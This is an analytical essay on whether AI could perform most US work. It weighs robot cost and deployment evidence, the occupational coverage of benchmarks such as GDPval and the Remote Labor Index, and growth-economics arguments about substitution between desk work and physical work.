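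Robots aren't the only systems that can do a task but cost more than the workers they would replace. Fortune (2024) reported on an MIT study of jobs that use computer vision, which found that AI could replace only 23% of the workers, measured by their wages, at a lower cost. For the rest, the systems were too expensive to install and run. It isn't surprising that this share is much larger than the share for robots, since vision software needs a camera and a computer, while robots also need arms, wheels and somebody to repair them.

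The 0.3% also leaves out most of what robots have already taken over, because the study weights tasks by the hours people now spend on them. When a car plant switches to robots for spot welding, the hours people spent on it disappear from the data. Firms have often already bought robots for tasks that robots do clearly more cheaply than people, so few or no human hours remain in those tasks. The figure for cost-competitive work is therefore small partly because of the method. It is still the right figure for a definition based on the present economy, but it is a poor guide to how much robots have changed work so far.

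The study projects that the cost-competitive share of hours would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year. A further 20% fall in price would raise the share only to 0.8%. 中村 notes that the authors also calculated what would happen if progress accelerated, and that the calculations hold wages and the content of jobs fixed.

Both of those assumptions matter for the crafts. If AI took over desk work and many accountants retrained as electricians, electricians' wages might fall, and a robot would have to be cheaper still to compete. If demand for building work instead grew faster than the number of builders, wages would rise and robots would become competitive sooner. Job content can change as well. A builder who buys wall panels with the wiring already inside moves some of the electrician's work from a changing site to a factory, where robots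 work much better. People then do less wiring by hand, even though no robot can wire a house.

These figures can be combined with the desk-only AI from earlier sections. If 46% of hours are physical, an AI that did everything else would do 54% of the work. With robots added, the total depends on the standard:

| What counts as automated | Physical work added | Total share of US hours |
|---|---|---|
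| Non-physical work only | 0% | 54% |
| Plus physical work that robots have done somewhere | 34% | 88% |
| Plus only the physical work that robots do as cheaply as people | 0.3% | 54.3% |

The totals are generous, because some of the 54% is interpersonal work that people may not want a machine to do. Even so, the AI passes a 50% threshold under either standard and fails a 90% threshold under both. At an 80% threshold, the result depends on which standard is used.

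### Robots in ordinary use

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, covers what autonomous robots could do as of February 2026. It excludes robots that follow a script or have a human operator, which are the large majority of industrial robots in use. It sorts 14 tasks into five grades, based on evidence about reliability, speed, cost and whether the robot could cope with new objects and places.

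| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash |
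| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Only the task in the first row clearly meets the standard of ordinary use. None of the 14 tasks is a whole trade, but the ones that most resemble craft work are near the bottom of the table. Connecting cables in a cramped case is a small version of what electricians do inside a wall, and assembling flat-pack furniture is a simple kind of carpentry.

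The tasks at the top mostly involve moving things or moving around. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates larger errors than handling objects, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. This fits Anthropic's finding that driving jobs are highly exposed. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines, and wheeled robots and drones deliver food in parts of several cities.

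Warehouses have the most robots. Amazon has deployed over a million, though most have limited autonomy. Its Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

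A count of machines or finished items doesn't show how much human work robots have replaced. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. The acceptance rate is good evidence of reliability, but the total averages only about 220 towels a day for each client.

Many robotics engineers doubt that humanoids will take over most work soon. Nautilus describes a staged debate at a conference in China about whether humanoids would be doing most people's jobs by 2050. A large majority of the audience of thousands voted no before the debate, and an even larger majority voted no after it. The question was only about humanoids, however, and Rivière and Denain say that a humanoid is rarely the best design for an industrial job. Someone could vote no and still expect wheeled machines and robot arms to do a great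 deal of physical work.

Software also spreads more slowly than its abilities suggest. Sartor and colleagues cite one study in which language models could complete about half the tasks accessible to them at average human quality or better, and another that found AI deeply integrated in only 11% of S&P 500 companies. Robots are at a further disadvantage because somebody has to build, deliver and maintain each one.

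### From a demonstration to a trade

To replace an electrician, a robot that connects a socket correctly in a laboratory would also have to do so reliably, quickly enough and in buildings it has never seen.

A success rate that looks high in a demonstration can be far too low for a job with many steps. If installing a socket takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the installation only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% about 98%. These figures assume that any mistake ruins the job, but robots can often try again. When the company Figure had a humanoid sort packages for an hour, the robot sometimes struggled but recovered. Wiring mistakes can be harder to catch than a package that lands the wrong way up, because a loose connection behind plaster may go unnoticed until it overheats.

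Warehouse robots such as Stretch succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% on a set of difficult household tasks that included turning a key in a lock. A robot can call for help when it gets stuck, as Vulcan does. This works well in a warehouse, where one person can look after many machines, but a homeowner with one robot would need someone to drive over.

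Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. In paid work, the longer hours don't fully make up for the slower speed. At a third of human speed, 20 hours of robot work equals 6.7 hours of human work, a little short of an eight-hour shift. At a tenth, it equals two hours.

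Robots doing craft work would also have trouble working 20 hours a day. Few people want drilling in their house at night, and on a building site the plastering has to wait until the wiring is finished. The best four-legged robots run for at most two hours on a battery. Wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground, which is common in half-built houses.

Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be "transfer", the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. In most demonstrations, engineers have trained the robot for one task in one setting. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, for example, it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock, whereas a locksmith has to open many different ones.

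How well a robot can connect cables depends heavily on the setting. The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs, and claims they are 99% reliable at human speed. This is impressive because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag, but every pack on the line is laid out in much the same way. No robot in the review had tried to connect all the cables inside an ordinary PC case, where space is tight and it is hard to see. An electrician rewiring an old house has both problems, and may not know where the existing cables run.

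Some evidence suggests that robots can transfer simpler skills to new settings. Physical Intelligence trained one of its models on data from about 104 homes, and the robot could then tidy bedrooms in homes it hadn't seen, though it often failed on the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. If these results extend to tools and building materials, the crafts will look much less protected from automation. For now, robots on building sites mostly do single steps such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying. Automating those steps could still raise productivity a good deal without replacing a whole trade.

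Of the tasks in the review, cooking has the widest gap between what robots have demonstrated and what the job requires. Chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, use Zippy's robot arms to cook meat on a hot plate, but the arms work at about 60% of human speed, and people peel and cut the ingredients first. Other robots have made an omelet or a peanut butter sandwich. At the time of the review, no robot had demonstrated learning new recipes from a few examples, which is roughly what Marcus's test of working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen would require. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries again.

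The table applies the four standards to all US physical work and to three kinds of job. The relatedness scores are averages for the job families that contain those jobs.

| Standard | All physical work | Packing | Welding | General repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | A ranking, so no share | High (+1.0) | High (+1.0) | High (+0.9) |
| Demonstration | 74% of physical hours | 97% of tasks | The weld itself; other tasks need extra machinery | Little, even in controlled settings |
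| Cost | Under 1% of physical hours | Competitive | About five times a person's cost | Little or none |
| Ordinary use | 2 of Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks | Picking and moving goods in warehouses | Repeated joints on car lines, by scripted arms | Some inspection by drones, but not the repair |

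## Checking how much work an AI benchmark covers

Most of the evidence that AI can do non-physical work comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and its score is usually the share of those tasks that an AI does well enough. OpenAI's Charter refers to a share of "economically valuable work", a much larger set of tasks. Multiplying the score by the fraction of all work that the test tasks represent gives a share of all work. An AI that passes 90% of a benchmark representing a fifth of the economy's work has shown that it can do 18% of all the economy's work. It may be able to do far more, but the benchmark provides no evidence about the other four-fifths.

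Finding what fraction of a country's work an AI benchmark covers requires knowing which occupations the designers sampled, which tasks they chose from each, and how much of the country's work hours or pay those tasks make up.

### How GDPval chose its occupations

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain that they started with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, then took the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total pay in each sector. (Retail has only four, which is why there are 44 and not 45.)

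The sector rule excluded most crafts before the digital test was applied. Construction and food service are too small to be among the nine sectors, which ruled out electricians, plumbers, carpenters and cooks. Many welders work in manufacturing, which is on the list, but they would almost certainly have failed the digital test.

For that test, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as either "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work". They weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. Counter and rental clerks scored 64%. If GPT-4o had labeled one more of their 16 tasks as manual, such as advising customers on the care of merchandise, they would have scored 57% and no longer counted as digital.

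Registered nurses scored 81% digital in GDPval, higher than concierges (71%) or shipping clerks (73%). The prompt offers only two labels, and watching a patient for signs of distress presumably counts as knowledge work rather than manual labor. GDPval's "digital" label therefore covers some work that a person can't do remotely.

### What the experts compared

People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done in their jobs. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

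For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled products from an AI and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons in which the AI's product was at least as good. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. In OpenAI's updated results, several models scored above 50% and the best reached about 74%.

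When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September 2026, the model needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The number of turns measures efficiency, not quality.

A model that scores 74% may still produce usable work in some of the other 26% of cases. When experts rated a sample of the products on which GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they called about 3% catastrophic. However, the requests are unusually clear. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues tested it on versions that were 42% as long and left out details such as where to find the data.

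A score also doesn't measure how much human time AI saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But when an expert had to check each output and redo the bad ones, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. A definition that requires AI to do the work without help should count the checking as human work.

### What a perfect GDPval score would cover

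The nine sectors produce about 76% of US GDP, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the economy GDPval covers, because the sectors only determined where to look for occupations. Real estate, for example, is the largest sector at 13.8% of GDP, mainly because GDP includes rents. Its five GDPval occupations earn about $62 billion, or 0.6% of US pay.

Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The BLS data in the section on weights imply that all US employees earn about $10.8 trillion. The table shows how much of that total a perfect score could represent if the test tasks are typical of the digital work in each occupation.

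| Pay included | Amount | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|
| All pay in the 44 occupations | $2.99 trillion | 28% |
| Only the share that GDPval labels digital | $2.76 trillion | 26% |
| The same, without registered nurses | $2.49 trillion | 23% |

The second row multiplies each occupation's pay by its digital score. The third row shows how much the result depends on a single doubtful label, the one for nurses, who together earn $323 billion.

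The share of hours is smaller, since these jobs pay well. GDPval's public tasks take an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 at typical wages for the occupations, or about $54 an hour. If everyone in the 44 occupations earned that and worked full time, about 27 million people would earn the $3 trillion. That is 17% of US jobs, and 17% of hours if everyone works the same hours. The true share is probably nearer a fifth, because GDPval has as many tasks for small, well-paid occupations as for large, low-paid ones such as customer service, which raises the average wage.

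So even a perfect score on GDPval would directly represent only about a quarter of US wages and less than a fifth of hours, neither of which is close to "most" work. Extrapolating further would be reasonable, since an AI that can do an accountant's spreadsheets can probably do an electrician's cost estimates, but that inference relies on the similarity between the tasks, not on the score itself.

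Even within the 44 occupations, the results have to be extrapolated, because the public tasks touch on 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues list, or 14%. The score also gives every occupation equal weight, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total, count as much as nurses, who together earn 180 times that.

A perfect score on GDPval doesn't show whether an AI can do manual trades. Suppose one AI can do all desk work but can't control a robot, and another can do the same desk work and also control a robot that rewires houses. Both would score 100%, though the first could do none of an electrician's physical tasks and the second could do nearly all of them. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the robot evaluations in the previous section.

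In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores wouldn't imply that AI can take over even digital professions from end to end, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. An accountant, for example, also has to work out which report the client needs and chase missing receipts.

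### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 domains, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project, and were worth more than $140,000 in total. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the paid professional's.

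When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate rose about sixfold in less than eight months. It is still far below the best GDPval score, although both benchmarks test paid digital work. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and includes media such as 3D models and animation, and its evaluators apply the standard of a paying client.

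One project requires a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and malformed, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model. Partly for this reason, an automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but anyone reading a benchmark score as a share of work should check whether people or an AI did the grading.

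Unlike GDPval, the index can't be converted into a share of US hours or wages, because its projects come from a freelance market rather than a list of occupations with known numbers of workers. A perfect score would be strong evidence about freelance work delivered as files. At most, it could represent remote work as a whole, which is about a third of US tasks by Epoch AI's count. The bathroom project requires a floor plan but no plumbing, so an AI could complete it perfectly without reducing the plumber's work.

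### Where agent benchmarks concentrate

GDPval covers more kinds of work than most benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, examines 43 benchmarks for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The researchers sampled about 10,000 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had a language model match each one to O\*NET's job families and work activities. In a check of 90 examples, human annotators agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

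Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks, though Wang and colleagues put them at only 7.6% of US employment. The difficulty of testing physical work explains only part of this gap. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of examples.

The 43 benchmarks together cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%), and GDPval alone covers 11. Wang and colleagues list only two benchmarks as physical, with 490 tasks between them, less than 1% of the total. An average over many agent benchmarks mostly measures programming, so it might rise from 50% to 90% without AI being able to do noticeably more of a manager's job, let alone a carpenter's.

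Job families are also easy to cover. Under this measure, a benchmark covers construction if a single example matches it, even one about scheduling a building project. Wang and colleagues note that many O\*NET activities don't specify whether the work is digital or physical. An agent that collects information from a website can match the same activity as an inspector who collects it from a roof.

### Text-based tasks across the economy

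*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT researchers, samples from nearly all occupations instead of choosing the most digital ones. The first version, published in March 2026, has results from more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, and the July version has more than 60,000.

The researchers first had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time each O\*NET task takes. About 63% of tasks passed. For a sample of these, GPT-5 wrote realistic examples that a model could answer in text, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more means that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and a 9 means that it is better than an average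 worker's. On average, 60% of answers got a 7 or more, and 27% got a 9.

The table combines the share of tasks that passed the first filter, from the March version, with the share of answers that workers found acceptable, from the July version. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the share of all tasks in a job family that the models completed.

| Job family | Tasks a language model can address | Acceptable answers | Completed share of all tasks |
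|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68% | 12% |
| Production | 26% | 68% | 18% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 69% | 20% |
| Food preparation and serving | 37% | 65% | 24% |
| Health care practitioners | 62% | 65% | 40% |
| Legal | 85% | 50% | 42% |
| Management | 91% | 56% | 51% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 56% | 52% |

The range from 12% to 52% comes entirely from the first column of figures, the share of tasks that are addressable. That share is about five times as large in computing as in construction, while acceptance rates across all 22 job families range only from 50% to 69%. The models did better on construction tasks than on computing tasks, which narrows the gap slightly. If workers had accepted 60% of the answers in every family, construction would have been at 11% and computing at 56%.

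The paper's acceptance rates are easy to misread on their own, because installation and repair rank highest and legal work ranks lowest. The 69% for repair is the success rate on the text-based part of the job, such as writing up a service report, and most of the job isn't in the sample.

The 12% for construction is uncertain. Only 665 of the roughly 61,000 ratings in the July data are for answers to construction tasks, though an error of ten percentage points in the acceptance rate would change the result by less than two. A larger problem is that "addressable" includes tasks that are only partly text. An AI might write an acceptable plan for finding an electrical fault, but somebody still has to open the wall, so counting the task as completed exaggerates what the AI did. The filter passed 63% of O\*NET tasks, while Epoch AI labeled only 34% as remote, which suggests that there are many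 such tasks.

The models are also old. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if progress continues at its recent pace, AI will complete 88% to 97% of their text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030. Multiplying these rates by the addressable shares gives 83% to 91% of computing tasks but only 16% to 17% of construction tasks. Better answers can't raise the construction figure above 18%, so any further increase would have to come from robots or from reorganizing the work so less of it happens on site.

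### Why designers stay with digital work

Patwardhan and colleagues say their budget limited the number of sectors and occupations in GDPval, but they don't give a separate reason for leaving out manual work. They list the absence of manual work, and of tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or communication between people, among the benchmark's limitations, and hope to build on this in later versions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work because it was designed to measure remote work. Mertens and colleagues excluded mainly physical tasks because language models can offer little help with them.

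Benchmarks across the field probably underrepresent physical work mainly because it is less convenient to test. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers favor areas where tasks are easy to describe and results are easy to check. An expert can compare two spreadsheets from home in an hour. To compare a robot's wiring with an electrician's, researchers would need two similar rooms, someone to stop the robot if it did something dangerous, and an inspector to open the walls afterward. They would then have to repeat the test in enough buildings to show that the robot could handle an unfamiliar one.

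Digital benchmarks may include tasks with physical-sounding names. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, recommend that designers state which work activity a task represents, under what conditions the AI does it, and what product the graders score. They sorted O\*NET's knowledge-work tasks into 18 activities, including "fabrication", which means making, installing or maintaining a physical object. The usual benchmark tasks they list for it are writing instructions and checking plans, so an AI could get full marks for fabrication on such a benchmark without anyone building anything.

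## Testing whether the remaining physical work limits the economy

A task-share definition uses the fraction of work that AI does as a proxy for the size of the economic change. Suppose an AI passed every benchmark of desk work and firms could run as many copies as they liked. Whether the economic change would match the industrial revolution would depend on how far plentiful desk work could substitute for physical work, which would be as scarce as before. If AI did the work of architects, accountants and receptionists for free, a new house would be cheaper, but somebody would still have to pour the foundation and pull the cables.

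### How easily one kind of work replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another in production. Suppose desk work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work. If firms respond by using 0.5% more desk work for each hour of physical work, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 10% more, it is 10.

If the elasticity of substitution between two kinds of work is below 1, people spend less in total on the kind that gets cheaper, and the scarcer kind holds back output. If it is above 1, they spend more on the cheaper kind, and the economy can keep growing just by adding more of it.

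Barnett's article for Epoch AI puts this into a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of non-remote work, and A is the general level of technology. The weight α says how much remote work counts, and ρ comes from the elasticity σ, since ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If we measure everything relative to today, so that A, R and N all start at 1, output also starts at 1. An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula becomes much simpler:

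Y = 1 ÷ [α/R + (1 − α)/N]

### What unlimited desk work would add

Barnett sets α at 34%, the share of O\*NET task statements that GPT-4o labeled remote. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the amount of remote work raises output to 1.20 times today's level. Ten times as much remote work raises it to 1.44, and a hundred times as much to 1.51. As the amount of remote work (R) grows, α/R shrinks toward zero, so output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5 times today's level. That maximum gain equals roughly two decades of ordinary American growth at 2% a year.

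A larger automatable share raises the ceiling. Non-physical work makes up 54% of working hours in Anthropic's count, so if AI does all of it, the ceiling is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2.

Strictly speaking, α is a share of spending, so counting task statements is the wrong way to measure it. For remote work, Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages is a better match and gives a ceiling of about 1.9. The choice of weights therefore affects both the size of the predicted change and whether AI passes a threshold.

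All of these ceilings assume that displaced desk workers do not take other jobs. Barnett assumes that about half of them move to non-remote work. Out of every 100 workers, 34 lose remote jobs, 17 of them move, and the non-remote workforce grows from 66 to 83. The ceiling rises in proportion, from 1.5 to 1.9, which is close to the doubling in Barnett's most conservative scenario. With the 54% share, the non-remote workforce grows from 46 to 73 and the ceiling rises from 2.2 to 3.5. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, displaced workers also move to other work, and the bottleneck is worse when they move slowly.

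The table shows the maximum output, as a multiple of today's, if AI supplies unlimited amounts of a given share of the work. It assumes that all work pays the same.

| Share AI does | Elasticity 0.5, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, half move | Elasticity 0.3, half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 54% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 4 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 15 |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and no workers moving to other tasks, raising the automated share of tasks from 0% to 10% lifts the ceiling on output by about a tenth, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the ceiling. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that when tasks are hard to substitute, automating the last ones is worth far more than automating the early ones. If the task share rises by a few points a year, forecasters shouldn't expect output to rise steadily with it.

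*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) estimates that living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the industrial revolution. With an elasticity of 0.5 and half of displaced workers moving, AI would have to do about 83% of all work before output could rise that much. At a 50% threshold, output could at most triple. Tripling within 10 or 20 years would still be far faster than anything in the industrial revolution, so someone who cares about speed might accept it as transformative. Anyone who cares about the eventual size of the change needs a threshold well above "most", and almost any share that high has to include physical work.

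### Barnett's case for a high elasticity

Barnett considers an elasticity of 0.5 unrealistically low. He took it from studies of food and other goods, the most pessimistic comparison he could think of, since no number of refrigerators will feed a starving person. In his preferred scenario, the elasticity is 10, and output grows more than tenfold once remote work has increased by a factor of 100 to 1,000, as it might if data centers hosted tens of billions of digital workers. Over a decade, a doubling of output means growth of over 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means over 25%.

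Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers shifted to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that may have been due to people leaving the workforce. He argues that GDP should have fallen much more if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work. Fitting the production function to the data gave him an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns readers not to take the exact number seriously.

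When an accountant moved from an office to a kitchen table, Barnett's data recorded one fewer non-remote worker and one more remote worker, but output barely changed because the accountant was still doing almost the same task. To learn whether desk work can replace wiring, we would need a case in which there was much less wiring and much more desk work. The lockdowns did cut physical work in some places, but the evidence there suggests that desk work didn't replace it, since hours fell furthest in the occupations that people couldn't do from home and extra desk work evidently didn't make up for the loss.

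Barnett himself raises a version of this objection, that perhaps many tasks could have been done remotely all along and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. He replies that AI could then take over a larger share of work, so the economic effect would be very large either way. This reply supports the doubling but not the tenfold growth. With an elasticity of 0.5 and half of displaced workers moving, a tenfold ceiling requires a remote share of 75%, but the highest earlier estimate for the United States is almost 50%.

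He also uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates found that most lie between 1 and 3, and that the true value may be nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias toward low estimates. These studies usually divide workers by education, which is a loose proxy for desk work, since surgeons, dentists and nurses have degrees but work with their hands, and many payroll clerks have no degree.

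A deeper problem with the comparison is that educated workers are good substitutes for less educated ones partly because they can do physical work, which a language model can't. An employer short of waiters can hire a history graduate, and the statistics will record a skilled worker replacing an unskilled one.

An elasticity of 10 also has a strange implication when the change is large. With a hundred times as much remote work, the formula puts output at about 31 times today's level. If every cook, builder, farmer and nurse then stopped working, output would still be about 30 times today's level. An elasticity that high can't be right across the whole range. The elasticity may be close to 10 at first, while firms move online the meetings and sales visits that never needed to happen in person, and then fall sharply once the remaining tasks are ones like repairing pipes and cooking meals.

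### Weak links

Many growth economists assume elasticities well below Barnett's. They call tasks "weak links" when a shortage of any one limits total output. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* regardless of how good its other parts were.

Charles Jones of Stanford is the best-known proponent of applying this to AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that people today have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet spread. Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks growth may well speed up, but only after machines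 take over the vast majority of the weak links.

One of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is close to the case of the desk-only AI. He supposes that AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and finds that GDP rises by just 19%. The formula above gives that result if the elasticity is 0.2, but it gives a doubling if the elasticity is 0.5. The same AI and the same task share therefore produce a fairly ordinary decade or the largest boom on record, depending on the elasticity between desk work and physical work, which nobody has measured.

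Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace workers in general mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower because those studies also capture firms handing whole tasks over to machines. They also point to the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. An input's share of income falls when it gets much cheaper but can't easily replace other inputs.

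Neither piece of evidence is specifically about desk work and physical work. An estimate by Anders Humlum is more relevant because it covers three broad groups of occupations. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) take their value of 0.5 from it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, and acknowledge that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. A value somewhat under 1 looks much more plausible than 10 for the next decade or so. Over several decades the value could be higher, because people change what they buy and firms redesign their products. For example, a builder can order wall panels from a factory, and a patient can send a photograph instead of visiting a clinic.

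Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of the growth in American productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950. Most of the gain comes from giving machines more tasks, because the remaining weak links still limit output when machines only get better at the same tasks. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

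The critics mostly dispute the pace of automation and how much the bottlenecks limit growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner.

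The weak-link argument applies less directly to physical work than it seems to. Jones's examples of what computers leave to people, deciding which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, are both desk work. The historical figures come from an economy in which machines never did all of the thinking. If an AI did all of it, the remaining weak links would be physical or would need a human in the room, and the ceilings in the table would be a better guide than the trend since 1950.

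### A share that shrinks as machines take over

Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies. Machines took over nearly all of its heavy work, and it now accounts for 1% to 2% of American GDP. Barnett contrasts this with textiles in industrial Britain, where power looms and spinning machines made cloth cheaper and demand rose so much that the industry's share of the economy grew. Remote work's share would shrink as farming's did if the elasticity is below 1, and grow as that of textiles did if it is above 1.

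Suppose remote work starts at 34% of spending and its amount grows 100-fold. Under the production function, its share of spending falls to about 0.5% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but rises to 97% if the elasticity is 10.

The AI does 34% of the work if tasks are weighted by spending in the start year, but almost none or almost all of it if they are weighted by spending afterwards. Weighting by wages afterwards makes the problem worse, because nobody earns a wage for a fully automated task, so every such task drops out of the total.

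If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, a definition that weights tasks by current spending is nearly impossible to satisfy until AI can do almost all of them. When AI makes a task cheap, the task loses most of its weight, and that weight shifts to the work people still do. AI could take over accounting, law, programming and design, and "most economically valuable work" would still mean cooking, care and construction.

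Start-year weights, such as those Karnofsky takes from the 2016 economy, avoid this, but they also count work taken over by earlier technologies. If 60% of a country's work was farm work before mechanization, tractors and harvesters now do most of the work as measured by that year's economy, so the country has already passed a 50% threshold without any AI. In the United States, machines took over farm work during the 150 years in which income per person grew at a steady 2%. A start-year share can pass 50% without any acceleration in economic growth if it takes long enough, so a definition that uses one should also specify how quickly the share has to rise.

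### Tasks that did not exist in the start year

A fixed list of tasks also goes out of date because people find new things to do. Computer repair, for example, did not exist in 1900. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and AI takes over 60 of them. If people then take up 30 new tasks, AI does 60% of the old list but only 46% of the new one (60 out of 130), so it passes a 50% threshold only on the old list.

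Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that workers gained about as many new tasks as they lost to automation between 1947 and 1987, and about half as many between 1987 and 2017. It is unclear whether AI would also do the new tasks, and Korinek's 2024 description of transformative AI includes cognitive tasks that don't exist yet.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, such as tilling the soil, and technology supplies new ways of doing each one, from hand tools to an ox and plow to a GPS-guided tractor. They point out that adding a task can lower output when every task is a weak link, because one more thing has to go right. Keeping the set fixed makes the model simpler, but it means the model can't represent an economy that grows by inventing things to do that need little physical work. If people spent most of their extra income on new kinds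 of software, entertainment and medical advice, the scarcity of electricians would matter less.

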